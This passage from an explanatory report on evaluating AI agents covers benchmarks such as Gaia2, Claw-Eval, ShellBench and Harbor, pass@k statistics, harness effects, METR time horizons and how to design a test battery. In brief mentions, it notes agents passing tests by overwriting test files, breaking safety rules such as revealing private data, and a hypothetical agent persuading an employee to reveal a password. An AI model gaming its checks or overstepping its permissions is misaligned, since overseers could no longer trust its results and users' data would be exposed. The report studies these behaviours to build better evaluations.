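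The user also tells the agent in advance what might happen. In an example from *GAIA2*, a set of conference slides, the user asks the agent to schedule two calls and to update the calendar if either person reschedules. One person then cancels and the other picks a new time. The agent is notified of each new email, so it needs to follow the conditional instruction correctly but hardly needs to notice anything by itself. An agent that overlooks unexpected files, as gpt-oss-120b often did, could still do well on this task.

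### Slow reasoning and missed deadlines

Raising GPT-5's reasoning effort from minimal to high increased its score on ordinary tasks (Execution) from 31.9% to 69.2%, but lowered its score on tasks that require acting on time (Time) from 5.2% to zero.

Froger and colleagues then repeated the Time scenarios with the clock stopped while the models generated text. GPT-5's score at high effort rose from 0% to 34.4%, and Claude 4 Sonnet's from 8.1% to 26.7%. Since only the clock had changed, GPT-5 had scored zero because it was too slow. But 34.4% is only half of its Execution score, so many of the scenarios were hard for other reasons.

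The harness may have made GPT-5 slower than necessary. It discarded the model's reasoning after every step, which Froger and colleagues acknowledge may not suit GPT-5 or Claude. Keeping the reasoning and summarising long histories made GPT-5.6 Sol write much less on ARC-AGI-3, but nobody seems to have tested this on Gaia2. GPT-5 at low effort was an average of 207 seconds faster on the Time scenarios when it could make several tool calls at once, but its score stayed low (1.0%, compared with 2.3%).

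People might miss some of these deadlines too. Froger and colleagues report that an average annotator can solve every task but takes longer than all the models, partly because people have to use the platform's graphical interface. Testing people on the Time scenarios would show whether a 27-second window is realistic.

The same conflict arises in computer games on a shorter timescale. *Realtime-Bench* (2026) gives the example of Tetris, where a model can compare positions at length while a piece is high above the stack but has to decide faster as the piece comes down. Because the right amount of thinking changes within a single task, a fixed effort setting can't always be right.

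One way to handle an environment that changes on its own is to combine fast and slow reasoning. *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (2025) tests this in three games, Freeway, Snake and Overcooked. As the games became harder and faster, an agent that combined quick reactions with longer planning did better than agents with only one of the two. *The World Won't Wait* (2026) moves the slow reasoning to the time between attempts, and a fast model uses the conclusions during play. A score from such a combined system doesn't show how well either model would do alone.

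### Deliberate faults in Claw-Eval

Making tools fail at random during ordinary tasks takes less work than building a simulation with its own clock and events. *Claw-Eval* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does this with a benchmark of 300 tasks. Of these, 161 are general office work with services such as email, calendars and customer records, 101 involve images, video or other visual material, and 38 are consultations with a simulated user.

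The fault experiments use the 161 general tasks. Each call to a service fails with a set probability of 0%, 20%, 40% or 60%. A failure is a message that the agent has sent too many requests (35% of cases), a server error (35%) or a delay of two to four seconds (30%). Three attempts at all 161 tasks with Claude Opus 4.6 cost about $300 without faults, and testing each further fault rate requires running them all again.

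The score for an attempt is

$$\text{score} = s_{\text{safety}} \times (0.8\, s_{\text{completion}} + 0.2\, s_{\text{robustness}})$$

where completion measures how much of the task the agent did. Robustness is the share of the tools hit by a fault from which the agent later got a successful response. If the calendar, email and taxi tools all fail and the agent gets the first two to work, robustness is 2/3. Safety drops to zero, and the whole score with it, if the agent takes a forbidden action such as emailing someone the task didn't authorise. An attempt passes if it scores at least 0.75.

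Without faults, Opus 4.6 passed 80.8% of the general tasks in at least one of three attempts and 70.8% in all three. At a fault rate of 60%, these figures fell to about 77% and 56.5%. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM 5 Turbo showed the same pattern, and the largest fall in the share of tasks completed in every attempt was 24 percentage points. Ye and colleagues conclude that faults reduce consistency far more than peak ability.

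Part of this difference is arithmetic. If an agent's chance of passing a task falls from 90% to 80% on each independent attempt, its chance of passing at least once in three attempts falls only from 99.9% to 99.2%, while its chance of passing all three falls from 73% to 51%. A small loss on every attempt would therefore produce the same pattern even if the agent were no more erratic. The fall in all-k success still matters to anyone who needs the agent to work every time.

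Handling these faults also requires little adaptation. At the 60% rate, 42% of calls return an error, so an agent that tries each call up to five times succeeds 98.7% of the time. A programmer could write that rule into the harness, as in ComtradeBench. The faults therefore mostly test persistence, whereas the colleague's email requires the agent to make a new plan.

The benchmark's standard scores don't measure persistence, because Ye and colleagues ran the main comparison of 14 models without injected faults. Without faults, every attempt receives full marks for robustness, and an agent that breaks no safety rule passes with a completion score of 0.69. Claude Opus 4.8, the best of the newer models they added, passed 75.2% of the general tasks in all three attempts, also without injected faults.

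Some tasks contain faults that the agent can't fix by trying again. In one, the to-do list has items due on days when the calendar shows a full-day training course, a staff meeting and a client visit. Each service returns consistent information, but the agent has to notice that the to-do list conflicts with the calendar. None of the 14 models passed this task on any attempt. In another, the user wants to notify "Manager Zhang", but the contact list has three people of that name. Nine models scored zero on all three attempts, because emailing any of these contacts without asking breaks a safety rule. These are single tasks chosen as illustrations, but they test something closer to handling the moved meeting than the random faults do. They still don't test timing, since the problem is there from the start.

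### What a grader misses without checks on actions

For each attempt, Claw-Eval records the trajectory, the logs of the services the agent used, and the final state of the environment. It uses fixed rules to check whatever a program can test, such as whether the agent sent an email to the wrong address, and a language model to judge the rest.

To measure what the service logs and final state add, Ye and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash grade more than 2,000 attempts by five models without them. It missed 12 of 27 safety violations (44%) and 15 of 118 failures to recover from errors (13%). Human reviewers who didn't know which system had flagged each missed case agreed with the full procedure on all 12 safety violations and 13 of the 15 recovery failures. Across all 14 models, Gemini 3 Flash missed 37 of 96 safety violations (39%).

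Ye and colleagues describe this as a comparison with "trajectory-opaque" grading, which is misleading because the language model acting as judge read the whole conversation, including every tool call, and the scoring program's code. When they also gave it the complete service logs, it missed the same 12 violations, so the advantage came from applying fixed rules to the records. A grader that saw only the final answer would probably miss more than 44%, but the experiment didn't include one.

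### Running a business for a simulated year

A Gaia2 Time scenario lasts at most five minutes, but business simulations cover months, during which costs accrue whether or not the agent acts. *AutoVend* (2026) points out that such tests have no task to complete. They run for a fixed span of simulated time and are scored on the economic result at the end.

*Vending-Bench* (2025) started this line of work. The agent runs one vending machine, ordering goods, tracking stock and setting prices. Each job is very simple, but the agents' performance often got worse over long runs. According to *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), one run takes roughly two thousand messages. A second version extends the simulation to a full year and adds suppliers who work against the agent.

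The final balance can hide the deterioration that the test is meant to reveal. Suppose one agent earns $10 a day for a year, while another earns $20 a day for the first half and then stops restocking the machine. Both earn $3,650. Only a record of the balance over time shows that the second agent failed halfway through.

A long run also doesn't guarantee that adapting matters. If prices and demand never change, an agent can set up a good routine in the first week and repeat it. *MerchantBench* (2026) makes a similar objection to long simulations in which the products and their demand stay the same. In its own test, an agent runs an online shop for 365 simulated days. The test covers eight models in two harnesses with 48 runs in total, or three per combination if the runs are evenly divided. Three runs give only a rough average, because one bad order early in the year can reduce the money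 available for all later orders.

### Clocks, event order and seeds

A running clock makes scores depend on more than the agent's decisions. Suppose a model generates 900 tokens to read the email and move the taxi. On a server that produces 30 tokens per second, this takes 30 seconds and misses Gaia2's 27-second window. On a server twice as fast, the same output takes 15 seconds and passes. A network failure or a queue at the provider can also make the agent miss the window.

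Froger and colleagues remove part of this problem with a simulated clock. The simulation pauses while the model responds, then moves the clock forward by the time it took to generate the response. Outages and request limits no longer count against the agent, but the provider's normal speed still does. System1-Arena also builds each model's measured response time into the simulation. A designer could instead count a fixed time for each unit of text. The score would then be the same on every server, but a model that really is faster would get no credit for its speed. Running the same scenarios with and without counting generation time, as Froger and colleagues did, separates the quality of a model's decisions from their speed.

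The order of events can also differ between agents. If the colleague's email always arrives at 9:10, a fast agent may have finished its plan by then while a slow one is still booking the taxi, so the two face different problems. Gaia2's Adaptability scenarios give both agents the same problem by scheduling such events relative to the agent's report. With this schedule, however, the email never interrupts an agent in the middle of its work.

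Gaia2 controls chance events with a seed, a number that determines all the simulation's random choices. With the same seed and starting state, the environment behaves the same way whenever the agent acts the same way. The model's answers still vary, so Froger and colleagues run each scenario three times. Vending-Bench is harder to repeat because language models write the suppliers' replies. *E-Commerce Bench* contrasts Vending-Bench with YC-Bench, a simulated year at a start-up in which the clients follow fixed rules and every run is deterministic, but the agent can't negotiate with suppliers.

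Using the same random seed doesn't guarantee that two agents face the same difficulties. If the seed makes each agent's third tool call fail, one agent may lose a calendar lookup and another an urgent booking. If every test uses the same seed, a script could also pass by replaying a successful attempt, as a script can on OSWorld.

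## What an agent score records and what may be concluded from it

An agent can complete a task on one attempt and fail it on the next, even when a seed fixes everything the environment does, because the model's answers vary. A benchmark score averages over attempts, tasks and sometimes harnesses. People who use the score usually want to know something else, such as whether the agent will handle future refunds correctly or whether it is incapable of something dangerous, and the average alone is not enough evidence for those conclusions.

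### Success at least once and success every time

Suppose an agent completes task $i$ with probability $p_i$ on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. Over $k$ attempts,

$$P(\text{at least one success}) = 1 - (1 - p_i)^k, \qquad P(\text{success every time}) = p_i^k$$

Averaging the first probability over all tasks gives pass@k, as in the replay experiments, and averaging the second gives all-k success.

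Real tasks differ in difficulty, which raises all-k success and lowers pass@k. In each row of this table, the agent passes 80% of single attempts:

| Chance of success on each attempt | At least one of three | All three |
|---|---|---|
| 80% on every task | 99.2% | 51.2% |
| 100% on half the tasks, 60% on the other half | 96.8% | 60.8% |
| 100% on four fifths of the tasks, 0% on the rest | 80% | 80% |

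Cubing reduces a low probability proportionally far more than a high one, so the easy tasks keep most of their successes. For two attempts, if $\bar p$ is the average chance of success, the average of $p_i^2$ is exactly $\bar p^2$ plus the variance of $p_i$ across tasks. The more the tasks differ, the further all-k success exceeds $\bar p^k$.

The agents in the first and last rows need different treatment. One may fail at any task, but the other always fails at the same fifth of the tasks, so its operator can identify those tasks and give them to someone else.

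All-k success measures how often an agent succeeds on all k attempts at the same task. For $k$ different tasks chosen at random, the chance that all of them succeed is $\bar p^k$, however much they differ in difficulty. For three tasks, this is 51.2% in every row of the table. An office that gives an agent varied work should therefore expect a lower rate of flawless runs than the benchmark's all-k figure.

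### Repeated attempts in ShellBench

In *ShellBench*, Koc, Washikar and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on 100 everyday tasks in November 2026. They grouped more than 10 million requests from users of personal assistants into common types and had developers build tasks from them, such as choosing a restaurant or replying to a clinic. The agent works in a folder with a median of 188 files, some of them outdated or contradictory. Each model ran in five harnesses, except DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which ran in four, giving 59 combinations of model and harness. Each combination attempted every task three times at each of three levels of reasoning effort, for a total of 53,100 attempts.

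| | One attempt | At least one of three | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the 59 combinations | 44.4% | 61.2% | 28.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.5% | 75.1% | 48.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra if all tasks were equally hard for it | 62.5% | 94.7% | 24.4% |

Astra had the highest average of the 12 models, but it succeeded on all three attempts for fewer than half of the tasks. The figure was 54.7% in Codex, the harness where it was most consistent. The last row, calculated from the formulas above, shows how much the tasks vary in difficulty.

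Astra passed all three attempts in 48.8% of cases, two in 14.8%, one in 11.5% and none in 24.9%. These figures imply that Astra passes its next attempt at the same task and effort level about 86% of the time after one pass, and about 23% of the time after one failure. We can therefore learn a good deal about a particular task from one attempt, but a failed attempt is weak evidence that the agent can't do it.

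MacAgentBench, a set of 676 tasks in Mac applications, shows a similar difference. Help Net Security's *macOS is becoming a proving ground for AI agents* (2026) reports that the best setup solved 85.2% of the tasks at least once in four tries, but only 58.6% in all four.

Some of the variation between attempts comes from the grading. In ShellBench, a language model judges 90 of the 100 tasks. When Koc and colleagues had it grade 40 unchanged submissions repeatedly, six received both a pass and a fail. An agent that submitted identical work three times could therefore fail to pass all three times only because the grading was inconsistent.

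### What a ShellBench pass requires

Each ShellBench task that a model judges has 5 to 13 criteria, and an agent must meet all of them to pass. One task asks the agent to choose a restaurant for four people with different diets, budgets and schedules, and to name the files that determined the choice. The agent chose the right restaurant in 522 of 531 attempts but passed only 152. In 331 attempts, its only mistake was leaving out some of the files, and these attempts got the same score as one that recommended a closed restaurant.

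The files were part of the request, so failing these answers is defensible. But we can learn very little from a pass rate of 28.6% about how well agents choose restaurants. Koc and colleagues rescored the same submissions without the criteria on naming sources and avoiding outdated information. Astra's score rose from 62.5% to 74.7%, and Meta's Muse Wonder 1.0 rose from 39.7% to 60.9%. Those criteria therefore accounted for much of the original difference in score between the two models. Codex moved from fourth to first among the harnesses, although the harness averages were so close that small changes could reorder them.

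The judge's failing grades are also less reliable than its passes. Human annotators graded a sample of individual criteria without seeing the judge's verdicts. They agreed with 186 of 198 passes but only 64 of 80 fails. The sample deliberately mixed different kinds of decision, so these proportions don't apply directly to the whole benchmark. Still, one mistaken fail turns a correct submission into a failed task, so the scores may understate what the agents achieved. The judge was GPT-6.1 Sol, one of the models being compared.

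### Whether the score belongs to the model or the harness

To separate the influence of models from that of harnesses, Shi and colleagues fitted a regression to the Harbor results:

$$\text{score} = \beta_0 + \beta_{\text{model}} + \beta_{\text{harness}} + u_{\text{benchmark}} + \varepsilon$$

Here $\beta_0$ is a baseline, $\beta_{\text{model}}$ and $\beta_{\text{harness}}$ are what a model and a harness add to it, $u_{\text{benchmark}}$ adjusts for how hard the benchmark is, and $\varepsilon$ is what remains. On a scale from 0 to 1, the best and worst models differ by 0.451, which is 5.2 times the difference of 0.087 between the best and worst harnesses.

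That ratio depends on which models are included. GPT-5 nano, a very small model, has the lowest coefficient. Without it, the models' coefficients span 0.237, or 2.7 times the harness range. The coefficients of the strongest models from the three companies, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, span 0.106, or 1.2 times the harness range.

The regression also assumes that a harness adds the same amount to every model's score. If one harness works better for Claude and another works better for GPT, that difference goes into $\varepsilon$, so the regression can't show when switching harnesses reverses the ranking of two models.

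ShellBench can reveal them, because nearly every model ran in every harness. These are the pass rates of its three leading models:

| Harness | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.2 | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | 62.4% | 60.0% | 63.0% |
| Pi | 65.3% | 61.0% | 62.6% |
| Hermes | 64.7% | 65.3% | 64.7% |
| Codex | 64.7% | 60.0% | 63.6% |
| Claude Code | 55.4% | 63.0% | 53.2% |
| Average | 62.5% | 61.9% | 61.4% |

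Astra leads Fable by 4.3 points in the Pi harness and trails it by 7.6 in Claude Code. The comparison uses only 100 tasks, so a different selection might erase the lead in Pi. The evidence for a drop in Claude Code is stronger, because both OpenAI models in the table score more than 7 points below their averages there. They also make far more tool calls in that harness. Koc and colleagues can't say why, because the prompt, tools and software all change together from one harness to another.

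Koc and colleagues conclude that the choice of model matters more than the choice of harness. Their results support this for the full range of models but not for the leading ones. An analysis of variance divides the variation in pass rates into a part due to the model, a part due to the harness, and a remainder due to chance and to how well particular models and harnesses suit each other. The first two rows below use the published shares, and the last row comes from applying the same method to the table of leading models.

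| Models compared | Model | Harness | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 11 tested in all five harnesses | 95.7% | 0.4% | 4.0% |
| The best five | 65.6% | 16.5% | 17.9% |
| The best three | 2% | 55% | 43% |

Someone choosing between GPT-6 Astra and Fable needs to know which harness the agent will run in, but can ignore the harness when choosing between Astra and the much weaker GPT-6 Luna.

In MacAgentBench, the OpenClaw harness comes with ready-made instructions for common chores. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 73.7% of all tasks on the first try with OpenClaw, compared with 39.2% when it had only screenshots, mouse and keyboard. On tasks that matched one of the ready-made instructions, it reached 89.4% with OpenClaw. On tasks without one, Help Net Security reports, most models did worse with OpenClaw than without it. The high score therefore partly reflects instructions that a programmer had already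 worked out.

Which harness to use depends on the claim. A company that wants to know how its product will perform needs the model's score in that product's harness. The best result from any general-purpose harness is more informative about what the model is capable of. For example, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 in one harness and 62.7% in the other, so the lower score only partly showed its ability.

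### How much success in untested situations is possible

Suppose that a battery's tasks represent 60% of the situations an agent will meet at work, and that the agent succeeds in 90% of them. Let $c$ be the share of situations that the battery represents, $s$ the agent's success rate there, and $u$ its unknown success rate in the rest. Overall success is

$$S = c\,s + (1 - c)\,u$$

Since $u$ can be anything from 0 to 1,

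$$c\,s \;\le\; S \;\le\; c\,s + (1 - c)$$

With $c = 0.6$ and $s = 0.9$, overall success lies between 54% and 94%. The width of this range is $1 - c$, or 40 points, whatever the agent's score. Adding more tasks of the kinds already tested makes the estimate of $s$ more precise but doesn't narrow the range.

We can narrow the range only by assuming or finding out something about $u$:

| What we know or assume about the untested situations | Overall success |
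|---|---|
| Nothing | 54% to 94% |
| The agent does no better there than in tested ones | 54% to 90% |
| It does no better, but at least half as well | 72% to 90% |
| It succeeded on 10 of 20 tasks drawn at random from them | 65% to 83% |
| It does equally well | 90% |

The fourth row uses a 95% confidence interval for $u$ of 27% to 73%. Twenty tasks of the right kind cut the uncertainty by more than half. People make the assumption in the last row, usually without saying so, when they treat a benchmark score as the agent's success rate at work.

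An agent's score in untested situations can fall below even half its tested score, which might seem a safe lower bound. GPT-5 at high effort scored 69.2% on Gaia2's ordinary tasks with many steps and zero on its tasks with deadlines. Testing only the ordinary tasks would not have revealed this failure.

The formula also requires $c$ to be a share of the situations that come up, weighted by frequency. The coverage figures for current batteries don't measure this, so we can't use the 56.5% of job families that agent benchmarks touch as $c$. The battery also has to contain the tested tasks in roughly the same proportions as they occur at work. If it doesn't, the 90% needs correcting before it goes into the formula.

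### What METR's time horizon measures

METR, a research organisation that tests the abilities of AI agents, publishes a widely quoted measure that is easy to generalise in this way. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced it as the 50% time horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds in half of its attempts. Length here means how long the task takes people with relevant expertise. A model with a two-hour horizon usually finishes much sooner than a person would, so the horizon isn't the time the model spends working.

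METR has a model attempt each task several times, then fits an S-shaped curve to the results. With $t$ for the time a person needs, the curve has the form

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $h$ is the 50% horizon and $\beta$ determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the length at which the curve passes through 80%, which is $h/4^{1/\beta}$. If $h$ is four hours and $\beta$ is 1, the 80% horizon is one hour.

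Because the curve has only two parameters, results on long tasks affect the estimate for short ones. Suppose a new version of the model improves only on long tasks, so that $h$ rises to five hours but the curve becomes flatter, with $\beta = 0.8$. Its 80% horizon is then about 53 minutes, shorter than before, although the model hasn't become worse at anything. One of the paper's main authors acknowledges this problem in a January note on the method's limits (METR, 2026).

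The same note warns against reading the horizons too precisely. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours and 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour and 49 minutes to 20 hours and 25 minutes. The suite has about 230 tasks from about 80 families of similar tasks, according to a later analysis by METR (2026), and few of the tasks are long. Since May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has carried a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current suite.

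GPT-5 has a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, but its success rate varies widely between tasks of around that length. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. As in ShellBench, much of the uncertainty about whether it will succeed comes from not knowing which task it will be given.

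### What METR's tasks leave out

The suite rewards the use of feedback. METR describes a typical task of several hours as debugging a complicated system in which each fix exposes new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried. The 2025 paper attributes the growth of time horizons partly to models getting better at adapting to their mistakes.

According to the January note, METR's suite has no tasks in which the agent exchanges several messages with a person. Its tasks are self-contained, but most projects that take people months require collaboration. So even if a model had a horizon of three years, we couldn't say whether it could replace someone on a three-year project by itself or only with regular feedback from a manager.

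The tasks are also tidier than most work. Each has clear instructions and a result that a program can check. The 2025 paper found that agents did worse on messier tasks. METR later found that agents' performance fell substantially when it judged their work as a whole rather than by automatic checks. Both results suggest that agents succeed less often in untested situations than in tested ones, though they don't show how much less often.

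Differences between subjects can be much larger. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) notes that all of the original tasks involved software or research, and it applies the same approach to other areas. According to METR's January note, horizons were similar in mathematics but 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight. A model with a two-hour horizon in programming would therefore have a horizon of about one to three minutes in visual computer use. Those estimates are from 2025, and models have since become much better at using computers, but they show that a horizon measured in one field can be badly wrong for another.

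Test developers' choice of tasks can also bias a score in either direction. METR, like others, mostly builds tasks that current models can't do but may manage within a year or two, which could make models look weaker than they are. But companies train models on huge numbers of tasks that a program can grade, so any benchmark that relies on automatic grading resembles the training and may overstate how well models do at work that a program can't grade.

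The horizon remains useful for measuring the rate of progress on software and research tasks, which is the purpose METR stresses. Horizons have grown from seconds to hours, so an error of a factor of two in one model's figure hardly changes the trend, though it matters a great deal to someone deciding whether to give the model a particular four-hour task.

### Three claims: it can, it will, it cannot

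People use agent tests to conclude that an agent can do something, that it will do it reliably, or that it cannot do it.

One genuine success is enough to show that an agent can do a task, whatever it would do in situations the benchmark doesn't test. But an agent that passes by overwriting the test files hasn't shown that it can repair software. METR therefore searches its results for attempts that exploited the scoring and has several people review the suspicious ones.

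Showing that an agent is reliable takes far more evidence. If an agent completes a task in all three attempts, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that its chance of success is at least 37%, since $0.37^3 \approx 0.05$. The January note estimates that measuring a 99% time horizon would take about 300 very different tasks for each range of task lengths. That number is plausible, because an agent that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of completing 300 independent tasks without a failure. The tasks would also have to be nearly free of faults. If 2% of them are impossible to pass, no agent can score above 98%, and every agent's 99% horizon will appear to be zero.

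Missing coverage also limits claims about reliability. If a set of tests represents 60% of the situations an agent will face, a perfect score guarantees only 60% success overall. A narrower claim can still be useful. If a company has shown that an agent reliably handles simple refunds in a certain harness, it can use the agent for those and send everything else to its staff.

To claim that an agent cannot do something, we have to rule out success under any reasonable conditions, including other prompts, harnesses and levels of effort. Three failures in three attempts are compatible with a success rate of up to 63%. If the agent fails every task in a battery that represents 60% of the situations, it could still succeed in the other 40%. This uncertainty is as wide as it is for reliability, but a single success in an untested situation is enough to refute a claim of inability. Limiting the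 claim to the tested situations removes most of its value, because such claims are usually meant to reassure people about situations that nobody can choose in advance.

Failures are also harder to interpret than successes because many things besides the agent can cause them. Harbor's reviewers rejected about a third of the hardest candidate tasks as broken. They found one task from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions, in which the grader had a wrong reference answer and rejected the mathematically correct answer in all 18 attempts. In a benchmark of speech and other sounds, the converted tasks gave agents only a written transcript, so no agent could recognise a speaker's emotion from the voice.

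Harbor-Index, the smaller set of 82 tasks that these reviewers kept or repaired, avoids many such faults, but its failures still have different causes. Nine models each attempted the tasks in two harnesses and failed 1,259 times. Shi and colleagues counted 453 attempts that ran out of time without an answer, 361 that came close, and 445 that were fundamentally wrong. Agents ran out of time in 42% of attempts in the general harness Terminus-2 and in 26% in the harnesses made by the AI companies. GPT-5.5 passed 19.5% of the tasks in Terminus-2 and 28.0% in OpenAI's Codex. Someone who had tested it only in Terminus-2 would have concluded that it could not do several tasks that it could do with other tools.

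### What this means for safety assessments

Some safety assessments need a claim of the third kind. Before releasing a model, a company may want to argue that the model cannot break into a well-protected network. If the model failed every test on a copy of such a network, the results would support a broader conclusion if all the untested situations were at least as hard, because the model would then presumably fail in those too.

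Real interactive situations can be easier than tests, however. An agent that can't find a software fault in a real network might persuade an employee to reveal a password, or wait until an administrator opens access for maintenance. The copied network offers neither opportunity, so the agent's failures there are no evidence that it would miss one. An assessment that concludes a model is incapable of an attack should therefore state which people, events and tools the tests included.

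A low average score can also understate the risk of an agent being used for attacks, because an attacker may need only one success, while an ordinary user wants the agent to succeed every time. If an agent has a 5% chance of breaking in on each independent attempt, it has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 attempts.

Other safety assessments measure how reliably an agent avoids doing harm in ordinary work. ShellBench includes such criteria, for example that the agent must not reveal a private calendar entry when it replies to a clinic. GPT-6 Astra did best, failing at least one safety criterion in 9.4% of attempts. Over ten randomly chosen tasks, its chance of at least one such failure is about 63% if the results are independent. Meeting every correctness criterion doesn't guarantee safety either, since 9.9% of the attempts that did so, across all models, failed a safety criterion.

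These failures vary in seriousness. On one task about freight charges, 40% of submissions recommended a duplicate or incorrect payment. In the tasks meant for publication, the safety criterion that agents failed most often was to make sure someone would collect a child from school, and an answer failed it if it didn't mention the child. Annotators confirmed only 10 of the 17 safety fails they checked. The 9.4% therefore measures how often the judge thought agents broke a rule, and Koc and colleagues acknowledge that they have no principled way to measure the harm.

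## How to design a battery that covers interactive and adaptive tasks

Testing a claim that an agent cannot break into a network requires different tasks from testing a claim that it handles refunds reliably. The designer of a battery therefore has to decide which claim to test first, then list the situations in which it is supposed to hold, and then choose tasks.

### From a claim to a list of situations

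In *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work*, Hua, Na and colleagues (2026) propose designing a benchmark in four steps. The designer first names the kind of work, such as coordination or troubleshooting, and then describes the setting, which includes the materials, the tools, the agent's role and the point at which its work begins. The designer next specifies what the work must leave for the next person or system, and finally decides what the score will check.

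Suppose a company wants to claim that an agent, in a particular harness, correctly handles at least 80% of routine requests from five departments, including legal and management. The company can go through past requests and note which of the four demands each one placed on the employee who handled it. A single taxi booking can include or leave out each demand:

| Demand | Absent | Present |
|---|---|---|
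| Using feedback | The request says which taxi firm has a car free | The agent has to try several firms and learn from each refusal |
| Discovering rules | The instructions include the firm's booking rules | The agent has to find out by trying that the firm needs an hour's notice |
| Dealing with another party | The request says where to collect the traveller | The traveller says so only when asked |
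| Responding to change | The meeting is at 10:30 from the start | An email moves it from 11:00 to 10:30 after the agent has booked |

In this design, a task counts as using feedback only if the agent has to find out facts about the situation from the results of its own actions. Under a looser definition, the other three demands would also involve feedback, since an agent can't learn a rule or hear an answer without observing something. Seven of the 16 possible combinations would then contradict themselves, because they include at least one of those demands but exclude feedback.

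### A design with eight combinations

Four demands, each present or absent, give $2^4 = 16$ combinations. A balanced half of them is enough to estimate the effect of each demand. One such half is the eight combinations with an even number of demands: none, all four, and the six pairs. Each demand is present in four of these and absent in the other four. Within each group of four, each of the other three demands is present twice, so their separate effects cancel out when we compare the two groups.

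With 50 tasks in each combination, the battery has 400 tasks. For an agent that passes half of them, the standard errors of the pass rate in one combination and of the effect of one demand are

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{50}} \approx 0.07 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{200} + \frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{200}} = 0.05$$

The 95% interval for an effect therefore extends about 10 points in each direction. The battery would almost certainly detect a 20-point drop in an agent's score when its surroundings change, but it could easily miss a 5-point drop. Crossing the demands still saves a lot of work, because every task counts towards all four comparisons. Four separate experiments with the same precision would need 1,600 tasks.

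Spreading the design over five departments gives each department ten tasks per combination, or 80 in total. A department's pass rate then has a standard error of about 6 points. The effect of one demand within a department has a standard error of about 11 points, so the battery can't reliably show whether change lowers pass rates more in legal work than in management.

A battery should present the same underlying problem with and without each interactive or adaptive demand. Ye and colleagues did this when they ran the same office tasks at several fault rates, so any difference larger than chance must come from the faults. Their task groups can't be compared in this way because they differ in more than one respect. MiMo V2 Omni passed 52.2% of the general tasks on all three attempts but only 15.8% of the consultations with a simulated user. That gap could come from interacting with the simulated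 user or from the subject matter of the consultations, which cover finance, law and science.

In the eight-combination design, the company would write 50 problems, ten per department, and make eight versions of each. Four versions of each problem have a given demand and four don't, so the problem's general difficulty cancels out. If half of the variation in results comes from differences between problems, the standard error of an effect falls from 5 points to about 3.5. But the results are then based on 50 problems rather than 400, and the agent has to start each version with no memory of the others.

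### What half of the combinations cannot show

Some demands may be harder together than their separate effects suggest. For example, an agent may cope with unknown rules and with change, but fail when a rule it has just learned no longer applies. To test for this, the designer compares the four combinations in which unknown rules and change are both present or both absent (no demands, all four, only feedback and another party, and only rules and change) with the remaining four. But feedback and another party are also both present or both absent in the same four combinations, so the designer can't tell which pair causes any extra difficulty. The other pairs overlap in the same way, and each demand's own effect is mixed with any special effect of the other three occurring together. Designers usually assume such three-way effects are small, but nobody seems to have tested this for agents.

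Running all 16 combinations takes 800 tasks and separates the effect of each feature from the effects of combining them. If the designer suspects an interaction between only one pair, such as unknown rules and change, testing each of the two alone adds just 100 tasks. Together with the "none" and "both" combinations, these complete a two-by-two comparison, which estimates how far the pair's joint effect differs from the sum of the two separate effects. The standard error of that estimate is about 14 points, so the comparison would reveal only a large difference.

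The half with an even number of demands also has no version with only one demand. For a help desk, where another party may often be the only demand, the half with one or three demands would be better, although it lacks the version with no demands.

Whichever half the company uses, the average over the 400 tasks doesn't estimate the success rate at work, because the combinations aren't equally common in the company's requests. Suppose an agent passes 80% of the tasks with none of the four demands and 50% in each of the other seven combinations. Its average on the battery is 54%. If 70% of the company's requests have none of the four demands and the other 30% fall in those seven combinations, its expected success rate at work is 71%.

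### Choosing realistic work

Wang and colleagues draw three principles from their study of 43 agent benchmarks. First, a battery should cover neglected digital fields such as management and law, or a broad range of fields, and should balance the skills it requires. Second, its tasks should be as complex as real work. In existing benchmarks, 27.0% of tasks require only one skill, and automatically generated sets such as ColBench tend to contain simplified fragments of real work. Third, the scoring should be detailed enough to show where an agent fails.

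These principles mostly concern the battery as a whole, while Hua and colleagues examine what each task's score checks. The two approaches can lead to very different judgments of the same benchmark. GDPval covers more skills than any other benchmark in Wang and colleagues' study and ties for the most fields. In one of its tasks, the agent must build a tool for assessing the risk of grant applicants. Hua and colleagues found that the public rubric doesn't check whether the tool works for all types of applicant, although the prompt requires it. Experts also compare the submissions with human work, and they may notice if a tool doesn't meet this requirement.

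Hua and colleagues call an unchecked requirement an evaluation gap if the task or the benchmark's claim states it. If only the wider workflow implies the requirement, as with the formal approval of the grant tool, they call it a scope boundary and consider the score valid. This is a sensible way to judge a single benchmark, but a designer could avoid every gap by claiming very little. The principle of coverage prevents that, because a field still counts as neglected however little each benchmark claims to measure.

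Neither approach directly addresses the four demands. Wang and colleagues want more tasks that involve interacting with others, and Hua and colleagues' list of 18 work activities includes coordination and emergency response, but any of these labels can also be applied to a fixed question. The record of the setting could easily include two more entries, one for who can respond to the agent and one for what can change while it works.

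For detailed scoring, Wang and colleagues suggest deriving intermediate checkpoints from recordings of people doing the task. This works badly for adaptive tasks if the checkpoints copy one person's steps. Someone may book a taxi for 11:00, then read the email with the new meeting time and change the booking, while an agent that reads its email first never makes the wrong booking. Checkpoints should record what the agent has established, such as the new time, rather than which steps it took.

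### Whether people can solve a task

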